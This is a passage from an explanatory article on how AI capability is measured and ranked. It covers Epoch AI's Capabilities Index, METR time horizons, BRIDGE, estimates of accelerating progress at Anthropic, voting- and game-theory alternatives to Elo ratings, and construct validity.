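where s is the benchmark's own noise level. (Epoch AI writes it σ_b.) If s is 0.10, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50% and 2.8 points at 98%. A miss of three points is therefore unremarkable in the middle of the range and a mild surprise near the top, whereas least squares treated the two alike. Because a beta distribution cannot produce exactly 0 or 1, Epoch AI moves such scores to 0.001 or 0.999 before fitting. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, after adjustment for guessing and similar limits, to get an ECI at all.

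The fit produces thousands of plausible sets of abilities, difficulties and slopes. Epoch AI stretches and shifts each set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, then reports each model's average ability and the range containing the middle 90% of its values. These two models have no uncertainty because their scores are the same in every set, so another model's interval describes its position relative to them.

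Epoch AI explains the slope with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The last row is the distance between expected scores of 20% and 80%, which is 2.77 logits, divided by the slope. ARC-AGI separates models sharply near an ECI of 145 but soon saturates. At an ECI of 160, the expected score is already 96%, compared with 76% on WeirdML.

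A shallow slope often means that a benchmark mixes easy and hard questions. If a benchmark's questions all had difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, models of ability −2, 0 and 2 would score 12%, 50% and 88%. If half the questions instead had difficulty −2 and half had difficulty 2, the same models would score 26%, 50% and 74%. The benchmark's slope would be smaller, even though each question would be as discriminating as before.

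Epoch AI can calculate the ECI with most cells of its table empty, but the result still depends on where the remaining scores come from. Some come from the companies that made the models, which may publish only flattering ones, so Epoch AI adds its own test runs and independent leaderboards. It warns that developers can train towards well-known benchmarks, and sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more. If they do, the ECI would understate the gap between open and closed models.

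Epoch AI refits the whole table when it adds new scores, so each one can slightly change every model's rating. OpenAI's o3 is at about 144 in one Epoch table and 147 in another, though the second may use a different reasoning setting. Comparisons between models should therefore use ratings from the same edition of the table.

### From ability to human time

An ECI score of 150 has no meaning by itself, so Ho and colleagues suggest two ways to interpret such scores. One is to compare them with the gap between familiar models. For example, o1-mini is about half a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" above GPT-4. The other is to convert the score into METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

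For the conversion, Ho and colleagues took the models that have both numbers, fitted a straight line from ability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of them, and tested it on the rest. The R² was 0.85, which means that ability accounted for 85% of the variation in log time horizon. Among the 18 single benchmarks with enough data for the same test, the median was 0.62. FrontierMath alone reached 0.97, but on only about ten models. The fitted line is

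time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

This gives just under 4 minutes for GPT-4, compared with about 4 minutes in METR's data. It gives 3 hours for GPT-5, compared with METR's estimate of 2 hours 17 minutes.

Frontier models, those that set a new record when they came out, gained 0.55 units of ability a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. That is about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. By the formula it multiplies the time horizon by 7.6 each year, a doubling about every four months. (The paper's main text puts it at around five months, but its footnote and its formula both give four.)

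Epoch AI reports that, on the current scale of its Capabilities Index (ECI), the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. When the ECI launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At that ratio, 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every four months.

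The straight-line trend and the comparison of early with late gains hold only if equal steps on the scale represent equal gains in ability, which the fit alone does not guarantee. The ECI also reduces each model's ability to one number, but Claude models do better than it predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on a visual one. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that ability isn't really a single number. They chose the simplest statistical model to see whether it would give useful results, and the prediction of time horizons is their best evidence that it does.

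### The time horizon as a response model

METR's time horizon looks like a different kind of measurement, but it comes from almost the same equation. METR gives an AI model a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records whether it succeeds. It also pays skilled people to do the same tasks and takes an average of their times, leaving out failed attempts. For each AI model it then fits a logistic curve to the results. With t for the human time of a task, and p for the AI model's chance of success,

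log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The time horizon h is the value of t at which p is one half. The right-hand side is then zero, so log₂ h = α/β. Putting that back into the equation gives

log(p/(1 − p)) = β(log₂ h − log₂ t)

This is the 2PL with log₂ h as the ability and log₂ t as the difficulty, except that METR gets the difficulty by timing people instead of estimating it from the AI models' answers, and each AI model, rather than each question, has its own slope β. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the method as item response theory with human time as a covariate. They compared the original fit with a version that gives all AI models the same slope, which makes it a Rasch model with known difficulties. The shared slope did better on 11 of 12 measures when tested on data left out of the fit.

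If β is 0.6 and a model's time horizon is two hours, its chance of success is 80% on a task of about 24 minutes, 65% on a one-hour task, and 35% on a four-hour task. METR also publishes these 80% horizons, since a tool that fails half the time has limited uses.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks would take a capable person who is new to the project, not how long the AI model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The even odds of success at a given horizon are an average across tasks, and the odds on individual tasks vary. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Human time indicates the average difficulty of a group of tasks well but leaves out much of what makes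 a particular task hard for an AI model.

Nguyen and Fithian estimated that missing part. In their fullest model, the difficulty of each of METR's 228 tasks combines a smooth function of the time a human takes, an effect shared by similar tasks and a remainder specific to that task. The function was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks took less added ability than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

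The human times also contain errors. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timings and used an expert's value. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried these uncertainties through to the results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain. Taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. If every human time is too short by the same factor, every horizon is too short by that factor and the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. The public data can't rule out such an error, which could arise if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks.

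The tasks must also be long enough to measure the models. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that would take people far longer and more open-ended ones, and found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The article gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original plot, which is eightfold growth a year.

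That is close to the 7.6-fold yearly growth that Ho and colleagues derived from benchmark scores. But they used METR's own time horizons to fit their conversion from ability to hours, so the two rates should be similar over the years that both cover, and the agreement between them is not an independent check.

Neither scale shows how well models do messier work. For the November update, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations and to score philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at the scoring. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times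 as long as Google's. Some gap is expected because METR's tasks, unlike much real work, are self-contained and have clear success criteria. But a gap that large makes ECI scores unsuitable for estimating the length of project a company can hand over to AI.

### BRIDGE: from model responses to human time

Timing skilled people is expensive, and it becomes more so as tasks lengthen. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, propose to estimate most task lengths from the AI models' results instead. Their method has three steps:

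1. Fit a 2PL to a response matrix with tasks from several benchmarks, including 170 from METR.
2. On the METR tasks, whose human times are known, fit a straight line from difficulty to the logarithm of human time.
3. Use the line to convert the difficulty of any other task into an estimated human time, and each AI model's ability into a time horizon.

The response matrix was 51% filled. Liu and colleagues counted a task as a success if the model solved it in at least half of its attempts. In the second step, the fitted line had an R² of 0.81, and each extra unit of difficulty multiplied the time a person needed by 2.26. A task two units harder than a one-hour task should therefore take a person about five hours.

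The case for a straight-line relationship between task difficulty and the time humans take rests on the fit to METR's tasks. Some argue that the line has to be straight because ability, measured in log-odds, rises steadily over time if capabilities grow exponentially. But a steady rise in ability over the years doesn't show how difficulty depends on human time.

A better test uses tasks that were not used to fit the line. SWE-bench Verified has 500 software problems that people have sorted into four time bands, from under 15 minutes to over 4 hours. BRIDGE's estimates matched these bands better than estimates based on plain success rates, and better than those of two language models that had read the task descriptions. On Cybench, a set of computer security challenges, 92.3% of the estimates were between half and twice the fastest human team's time, but the R² was only 0.45. Liu and colleagues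 also had to leave out every challenge that no model had solved, because the difficulty of such tasks can't be estimated reliably. Estimates of human time for those challenges would be the most useful for judging future models.

When abilities are converted to time, the time horizon of frontier models doubled about every six months and had reached roughly two hours. Liu and colleagues call this independent validation of METR's trend. It is partly independent because most of the tasks are new, but the conversion from difficulty to hours relies on METR's tasks and human completion times, so an error in those times would affect both trends.

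BRIDGE and the ECI also rank some models differently. The ECI ranked Gemini 3 Pro first at the time, while BRIDGE ranked Claude Opus 4.5 above it. Liu and colleagues suspect that the rankings differ because of the choice of benchmarks, which is the most likely reason. The choice of benchmarks affects any index of this type, because the single ability it estimates is whatever its tests have in common.

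### Has progress sped up?

A common scale lets an analyst measure whether models are improving faster than before, which isn't possible with a benchmark that saturates after two years. Anthropic tracks this with AECI, its own version of the ECI. According to the online note *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic applies Epoch AI's method to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few scores link the internal tests to the public ones, so AECI numbers are not comparable with Epoch AI's. To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one.

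METR used AECI in late 2026 to judge how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable calculations gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also considered interviews and internal training data, and judged overall that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

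A ratio of slopes can be high because scores rose quickly in the later period or because they rose slowly in the earlier one. If scores now rise by 27 points a year, an earlier rate of 14 gives a ratio of 1.9, and a rate of 18 gives 1.5. METR noted that Anthropic's comparatively slow past growth could have raised the estimate, as could models tuned to the benchmarks.

The slopes also don't show what caused the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributed about 80% of it to AI, with substantial uncertainty, and found that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. But METR had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

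In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, less than a year away. The index is weak evidence for a date because it covers tasks with checkable answers, and METR found that AI systems had not yet done major model-training work independently.

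Public data also point to a speed-up, at least in some fields. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, all weighted towards programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes it easy to train models by trial and error. It found no similar acceleration on WeirdML, but it had only about a year of scores from before the reasoning models and could easily have missed one. Anthropic's index and Epoch AI's also sometimes disagree about recent models. Benjamin Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that Anthropic's contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics affects the upper end of Epoch AI's more. If so, a measured speed-up applies to the kinds of task in the index, and a company that selects mostly internal coding tests will mainly learn how fast its models are improving at code.

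## The case for game theory and voting rules instead of one ladder

An Elo or Bradley–Terry rating depends on the choice of opponents, just as a capability index depends on the choice of tests. Some researchers in game theory and voting theory think the solution is to give up the ladder, a single list of ratings from best to worst. They object that a ladder can't show that one program regularly beats another with a higher rating. They also object that a rating depends on average results, so anyone who can add opponents or prompts can change it.

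Rock-paper-scissors shows how badly a single ladder can predict results. Rock, paper and scissors each win one pairing and lose the other, so their ratings are equal and predict even chances in every game, although the result of every pairing is certain.

### A cycle among Go programs

Real programs can form cycles too. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, looked at a version of AlphaGo with a value network, which judges positions, a version with a policy network, which suggests moves, and an older program called Zen. Here are the actual win rates and the predictions of two rating systems:

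| Pairing | Actual | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-net version beats policy-net version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy-net version beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats value-net version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo gets the favourite wrong in two of the three pairings. These ratings were fitted to eight Go programs, but no set of ratings could predict all three favourites correctly, because the value-net version would have to be rated above the policy-net version, the policy-net version above Zen, and Zen above the value-net version.

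A simple test shows whether Elo ratings can reproduce a table of win probabilities. With p_ij for i's chance of beating j, add up the log-odds around any three players:

log(p_ij/p_ji) + log(p_jk/p_kj) + log(p_ki/p_ik) = 0

In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that i beats j, j beats k and k beats i are θ_i − θ_j, θ_j − θ_k and θ_k − θ_i, which sum to zero. Balduzzi and colleagues show that, conversely, if these log-odds sum to zero for every trio, some set of Elo ratings gives all the win probabilities exactly.

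A perfect record has infinite log-odds, so suppose that the policy-net version's true chance of beating Zen is 99%. The three log-odds are then 0.85, 4.60 and 0.41, which sum to nearly 6 instead of zero.

The Hodge decomposition splits a table of log-odds into a part that ratings can explain and a part that they can't. A player's rating is its average log-odds over all n players, with zero for the player against itself:

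r_i = (1/n) Σ_j log(p_ij/p_ji)

The differences between these ratings make up the transitive part, and the remainder is the cyclic part:

| Pairing | Log-odds | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-net version over policy-net version | 0.85 | −1.10 | 1.95 |
| Policy-net version over Zen | 4.60 | 2.65 | 1.95 |
| Zen over value-net version | 0.41 | −1.54 | 1.95 |

The cyclic part has the same size in every row, like a current flowing round a loop. Each program gains 1.95 in one pairing and loses 1.95 in the other, so the cyclic part disappears from the averages. (An Elo fit balances total wins instead of log-odds, so its ratings differ somewhat from these averages when the cyclic part isn't zero.)

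A table of results can have a cyclic part even when the wins don't form a cycle. In the earlier trio of 7–3 results, the log-odds around the triangle sum to 0.85 + 0.85 − 0.85 = 0.85, but they would sum to zero if the table had no cyclic part.

Multidimensional Elo keeps the ratings and gives each player two more numbers, x and y, to capture some of the cyclic part:

logit P(i beats j) = r_i − r_j + x_i y_j − y_i x_j

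The extra term changes sign when i and j swap places, as log-odds must. With x and y as coordinates, three players spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1.59 reproduce a rock-paper-scissors game with 90% win rates, even though all three ratings are zero. Giving each player several skill scores and adding them with fixed weights could not reproduce this cycle, because the total is still a single number.

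For the eight Go programs, the extra numbers cut the error in the predicted win rates by more than half, from 0.85 to 0.35 (the square root of the summed squared errors). Some improvement was inevitable, because the model uses three numbers per program to fit only 28 pairings. But it also correctly predicts the favourite in each pairing of the triangle, which no ladder can do.

### Copies and Nash averaging

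Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* that multidimensional Elo ratings can still change when someone enters extra copies of a player. Ordinary ratings have the same weakness. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time, and someone enters a second copy of C. If all pairs play equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit puts B about 90 points above both copies of C and 180 points above A, even though A still beats B 99% of the time. This happens because B nearly always beats the added copy, while A nearly always loses to it.

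Copies of a player can also distort the rating gaps when the order is clear. In an example from Lanctot and colleagues, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. Ratings fitted to these three players give A a 78% chance of beating C. With ten copies of B, the prediction drops to 63%.

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging to solve this problem. Imagine two managers who each choose a player, or a set of probabilities for picking one at random. A manager's payoff is the expected log-odds that their player beats the other manager's. At a Nash equilibrium, neither manager can do better by changing their probabilities. If one player beats all the others, both managers choose it. If several equilibria exist, the method uses the one that spreads the probabilities most evenly. With q_j for the equilibrium probability of choosing j, a player's Nash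 average is

Σ_j q_j log(p_ij/p_ji)

which is its expected log-odds against the equilibrium mix. For the cycle of A, B and C, where each 99% win rate is worth 4.6 logits, the results are:

| | A | B | C | Copy of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium probability without the copy | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | – |
| Equilibrium probability with the copy | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Plain average of log-odds with the copy | −1.15 | 1.15 | 0 | 0 |
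| Nash average with the copy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two copies share the probability that C had alone, so A's Nash average is still 4.6/3 − 4.6/6 − 4.6/6 = 0. An evaluator can therefore include every available player without first deciding which ones are duplicates.

However, Nash averaging often produces ties at the top, because every player with a positive equilibrium probability has the same Nash average. The three Go programs all tie at zero, even though one of them always beats another.

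Tiny changes in the results can also change Nash averages a lot. Suppose A beats B 82% of the time, B beats C 82% of the time, and A and C are almost even. If C wins 50.1% of its games against A, all three have a Nash average of zero. If A wins 50.1%, it beats both of the others and both managers always choose it, so B's Nash average drops to −1.5. With only a few hundred games between A and C, whether B ties for first or comes clearly last depends on luck.

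Nash averaging also works on a table of agents and tasks, where one manager chooses agents and the other chooses the tasks on which those agents do worst. When Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to 20 agents on 54 Atari games, human players tied with the best programs. They concluded that the usual average overstates the programs' lead because the collection has too many games that suit them.

Lanctot and colleagues found that the result depends heavily on which agents are in the table. With eight programs, the equilibrium used only four of the 54 games, and four programs tied for first. When they added a human and a random player, the equilibrium again used four games, but only one was the same, and the human replaced one of the programs in the tie for first.

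Nash averaging is harder to defend on AgentBench, a test of language models as agents. GPT-4 came first on every task except web shopping. Nash averaging put 86.5% of the weight on web shopping and none on six of the eight tasks, so GPT-4 tied with GPT-3.5 Turbo. This is useful for finding GPT-4's weak spot but a poor guide to which model is the better agent.

*Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) explains that Nash equilibria are hard to compute, and hard to choose between, in games that have more than two players or aren't zero-sum. *α-Rank* (2019) uses a model of evolution instead. Everyone in a population plays the same strategy until a mutant with a different one appears. The mutant is likely to take over if it does better, and the parameter α sets how strongly its success affects its chances. A strategy's score is the share of time the population spends playing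 it in the long run.

Rock, paper and scissors each score 0.33 under α-Rank, but adding copies can change these scores too. If the cycle above includes a second copy of C and α is very large, the population leaves A twice as often because two mutants can now replace it. A and the two copies of C then score 0.2 each, and B scores 0.4.

### Prompts as voters

Voting theory offers another way to combine results. In Lanctot and colleagues' Voting-as-Evaluation, AI models are the candidates and each task is a voter that ranks them by score. Only the order within each task matters, so scores from different tasks don't have to be converted to a common scale. On Arena, each prompt can also be a voter, but it ranks only two models.

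In voting terms, a Bradley–Terry ranking already amounts to a Borda count, which gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks below it. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reproduces a proof that, with unlimited data, Bradley–Terry abilities rank candidates in the same order as their Borda counts. With limited data, the two rankings still match if all pairs are compared equally often.

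The fitted abilities make each model's predicted wins equal its actual wins. If model i has a higher fitted ability than model j, it has a better predicted chance than j against every other opponent, and better than even odds against j. So when all pairs meet equally often, i must have more total wins than j. Arena weights its votes to imitate equal numbers of battles, so its ranking is close to a Borda count among models that have met each other.

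The Borda count can rank a model first even though most voters prefer another. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with five voters. Two rank the candidates A, B, C, and three rank them C, A, B. C beats both A and B by 3–2, so it is the Condorcet winner, a candidate that beats every rival in a head-to-head majority vote. But A has 7 Borda points and C has 6. A Bradley–Terry fit also puts A above C, by 53 Elo points, and predicts that A would win 58% of their contests, though it won 40%.

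Ranking A first is reasonable for someone who wants one model for every kind of prompt, because A never comes last, while C comes last for two out of five voters. But the ranking misleads readers who think a higher rank means that most voters prefer that model's answers.

Condorcet methods always rank a Condorcet winner first if there is one. One of them, the Kemeny–Young method, chooses the ranking with the fewest disagreements, where a disagreement is one voter ordering one pair of candidates the opposite way. In the five-voter example, the ranking C, A, B has four disagreements and A, C, B has five. Finding the best ranking soon becomes impractical as the number of candidates grows, because 16 candidates have about 21 trillion possible orders.

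Soft Condorcet Optimization makes the problem manageable by giving each candidate a rating θ and replacing each disagreement with a smooth penalty. When a voter prefers i to j, the penalty is

1 / (1 + e^((θ_i − θ_j)/τ))

where τ sets how smooth the penalty is. The penalty never exceeds 1, so a single surprising result can't have a large effect, whereas the Bradley–Terry penalty grows without limit. The ratings with the lowest total penalty put a Condorcet winner first, but the software can settle on a worse solution. In tests on groups of real elections and rankings with up to 500 candidates, it put the Condorcet winner first 92% to 100% of the time. With more candidates, it did so only 56% of the time.

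*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) combines game theory with voting. It uses α-Rank to rank 16 candidates within each game, then treats each game as a voter and merges the rankings with Soft Condorcet Optimization.

### Choosing a winner by lottery

Voting theorists compare methods by the properties they guarantee. Lanctot and colleagues consider three of them important for AI evaluation:

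| Method | Picks a Condorcet winner if there is one | Copied candidates change nothing | Winner on two sets of tasks also wins on both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | No | No | Yes |
| Kemeny–Young | Yes | No | No |
| Ranked pairs and Schulze (two other Condorcet methods) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximal lotteries | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No method that names a winner without chance can have both the first and third properties. A maximal lottery avoids this limit by giving each candidate a probability of winning, such that a candidate drawn with these probabilities at least breaks even, on average, against every other candidate. The lottery is also a Nash equilibrium, but its payoffs are vote margins instead of log-odds, and the output is the probabilities themselves.

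In the Go triangle, the value-net version beats the policy-net version by a margin of 40 points, the policy-net version beats Zen by 100, and Zen beats the value-net version by 20. In a three-way cycle, each player's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so the value-net version gets 62.5%, Zen 25% and the policy-net version 12.5%. Elo gives its highest rating to the policy-net version, which has the smallest of the three probabilities.

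To get a full ranking, Lanctot and colleagues remove the winners and repeat the calculation on the rest. On AgentBench, each of the first six rounds had a single clear winner, starting with GPT-4. The seventh was a lottery between two models, with probabilities of 0.56 and 0.43. One of them, text-bison-001, had almost the same overall score as the sixth-place model, text-davinci-002, but the latter beat every remaining model on a majority of tasks.

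Maximal lotteries can change abruptly when the mix of voters changes slightly. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three models and two language groups. English speakers prefer model 1 to model 2, model 2 to model 3 and model 1 to model 3, each by 80% to 20%. Spanish speakers agree on the first two pairings but prefer model 3 to model 1 by the same margin. If 49% of the voters speak English, the lottery gives models 1 and 3 a probability of 49.5% each. If 51% do, it gives model 1 a probability of 100%.

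To prevent this, Khalaf and colleagues choose the lottery with the best result in its worst group. On Arena votes split by language, the ordinary maximal lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while their method divided the probability among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. This protects language groups that would otherwise be outvoted, but someone has to decide which groups to protect.

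Some disagreements between users don't show up in any table of pairwise results. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) constructs two populations of users that produce the same table for six models, a to f. In one, 60% of users rank the models from a to f and 40% rank them from f to a. In the other, every user's favourite is a, b or c. A Bradley–Terry fit ranks a, b and c at the top for both populations, even though they are the three models that 40% of users in the first population like least.

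Haghtalab and colleagues therefore want every top-k list to satisfy local stability, which means that no more than a fraction 1/k of users prefer any one model outside the list to every model on it. In the first population, 40% of users prefer f to all of the top three, more than the permitted third.

Checking this requires several comparisons from each user, roughly in proportion to k. The theoretical guarantee is also weak. For a fixed list of k models, the algorithm limits the fraction of unhappy users to a little over 16/k, which is more than 100% for a top ten and so rules nothing out. The algorithm did much better than this guarantee in simulations based on Arena data.

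### Deviation ratings

Copied prompts can distort a ranking as much as copied models. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) handles both with a three-player game. One player picks a model, the second picks a rival and the third picks a task. The first player's payoff is their model's score on the task minus the rival's, and the second player's is the reverse. The third player's payoff is the size of the gap, which rewards them for picking tasks that separate the models.

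Nash equilibria are hard to find in a three-player game like this, so Marris and colleagues use a coarse correlated equilibrium. Imagine a referee who draws a model, a rival and a task together from a list of combinations with fixed probabilities. The list is an equilibrium if no player could gain, on average, by ignoring the referee and always making the same choice. A model's rating is what the player would gain on average by always choosing that model, which at equilibrium is zero or less. Many lists are equilibria, so the method finds the ratings as follows:

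1. Choose the probabilities that make the largest gain from deviating as low as possible.
2. Fix the ratings of the choices whose gains can't go any lower.
3. Repeat for the remaining choices until everything has a rating.

Each round is a linear program, a standard type of problem that software can solve efficiently. Adding a copy of a model or task repeats an existing constraint, so the ratings don't change.

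Marris and colleagues tried the method on LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro tied for first. Each was strong on a different task, such as code generation for Claude and summarising for Gemini. The Elo ranking was almost the same as the ranking by plain average. The tie is informative if users can choose a different model for each job, but it doesn't help someone who has to pick one for everything.

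Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested a similar three-player method against deliberate manipulation. They started with 500 prompts and 17 models, then added up to 500 duplicates of prompts on which the leader, Gemini 1.5 Pro, did badly. Its Elo rank had fallen sharply by the time they had added 250, but its equilibrium rank stayed the same. (Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the judge, so the original ranking may have favoured it, but that doesn't affect the comparison before and after the duplicates.)

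### The reply from defenders of ratings

Defenders of ratings reply that these methods need more data. Arena usually shows two models' answers to each prompt, while the three-player methods need every model's results on every prompt. Marris and colleagues used LiveBench for this reason. Liu and colleagues used an AI judge to fill their table. It gave eight verdicts on each of 136 pairs of models for each of 500 prompts, or 544,000 verdicts. People could not realistically supply that many for a list that changes every week.

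Maximal lotteries need only the totals for each pair of models, but on a long list many pairs have never been compared. Khalaf and colleagues enter a margin of zero for these pairs, which treats a strong model and a weak one as equals. A Bradley–Terry estimate based on shared opponents can be wrong, but it is usually better than assuming an even match.

Some voting methods handle missing matchups better than others. In simulated tournaments by Lanctot and colleagues (2024), maximal lotteries and the Borda count did badly when many pairs had not met, while Soft Condorcet Optimization was the most accurate method when at least 59% of pairs were missing. Elo was about as accurate as Soft Condorcet Optimization when opponents met at random, but less accurate when players mostly met opponents of similar strength.

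Soft Condorcet Optimization also predicted real games slightly better than Elo. On records of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, it put 8.1 of the 21 pairs of players in the wrong order per game, compared with 8.3 for Elo. The 8.1 is the lowest error it reached during fitting, measured on the test games, so the true advantage may be smaller.

The alternatives' results are also harder to interpret. An Elo lead predicts a win rate that anyone can check against more games. A 62.5% share of a maximal lottery is not a win rate, and a deviation rating of zero means only that a player who always chose that model would lose nothing at a particular equilibrium. Lanctot and colleagues (2024) themselves list Elo's merits: it is simple, estimates the win rate between any two players and can update after every game.

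The two sides also disagree about how ratings should treat repeated prompts. Liu and colleagues consider them redundant and think a rating should ignore the repetition. Lanctot and colleagues (2023) object that this leaves no way to give important tasks more weight. If a thousand Arena users ask for help with an email, that is good evidence of what people want from a chatbot, and a ranking for the public should reflect it. But the ranking should not give a prompt more weight because one company submitted it a thousand times. The prompts look the same in both cases, so an evaluator needs to know who sent them.

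A ladder loses more information when real contests are cyclic more often. When a few programs can all play each other hundreds of times, as in a Go tournament, evaluators can publish the full table of results and check it for cycles with little extra work. With hundreds of chatbots and few votes for most pairs, a Bradley–Terry ranking is the more practical default. The alternatives are most useful for the leading models, which have been compared with each other often enough to fill in the table.

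## The objection that a fitted score is not yet a measurement

People usually want to use ratings not only to predict win rates but also to conclude that the higher-rated AI model is more capable, and that a gain of 200 points is twice the improvement of a gain of 100. Measurement theorists object that a good fit justifies neither conclusion. It shows that one number per AI model summarises the results well, but that number may not measure an ability, and a point may not represent the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale.

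Truong and Koyejo explain the difference between a score and a measurement with a thermometer. The height of the mercury is a score, and it counts as a measurement of temperature only because physicists know how heat makes mercury expand. Nobody has a comparable theory of how reasoning ability produces answers to benchmark questions.

### What construct validity requires

Psychologists use the word construct for a property that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety or reasoning ability. A test has construct validity if it really measures the construct that its authors had in mind. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies the idea to language-model benchmarks and separates it into several parts. For a mathematics benchmark, they amount to these questions:

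| Kind of validity | Question |
|---|---|
| Face | Does it look like a test of mathematics? |
| Content | Do the problems cover all the important parts of mathematics? |
| Convergent | Do its scores agree with scores on other mathematics tests? |
| Discriminant | Do they agree less with scores on tests of other things? |
| Criterion | Do they predict results that matter outside the test? |

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats the convergent and discriminant questions as the core of construct validity. The discriminant question is hard to answer for language models because newer models tend to improve on nearly everything at once. If scores on a mathematics benchmark correlate as strongly with scores on a law benchmark as with scores on another mathematics benchmark, they are not evidence of a specifically mathematical ability.

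Psychometricians disagree about what such evidence can prove. Lee Cronbach and Samuel Messick treated validity as a matter of degree, with each confirmed prediction adding to it. Denny Borsboom holds that a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. Correlations alone can't establish that. Income, education and job prestige tend to rise together, so a single index of social status summarises them well, but the index doesn't cause anyone's income. A capability index could likewise summarise scores without measuring anything that causes them. Larger training runs might improve law and programming separately, and a statistical model with a single ability would still fit the scores on both.

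Borsboom's standard is demanding, but AI researchers are better placed to meet it than psychologists, because they can train copies of a model that differ in only one respect. Without such experiments, it is safest to treat "general capability" as a name for a pattern in the scores.

### Changing the test or changing the model

Rasch's followers and other users of item response theory disagree partly about what a unit of ability should mean. One extra logit of ability multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor on every question only if all the questions have the same discrimination.

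Rasch's followers require a test to fit his model and discard questions that don't. Other users think the model should describe the data, so they add parameters until the curves fit. According to Truong and Koyejo, this second group replies to the Rasch school that real data never fit perfectly and that discarding questions loses information.

A Rasch test has units that mean the same on every question it keeps, but the questions discarded for not fitting the model may be those that users care about most. A richer model can keep nearly all the questions but loses the common unit. Mokken scaling assumes only that stronger test-takers do at least as well as weaker ones on every question, so it can rank test-takers but gives no units.

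Even a perfect Rasch test measures only success at answering its questions. A pupil with twice another's odds of solving an algebra problem isn't necessarily twice as good at algebra.

### The same answers on a stretched scale

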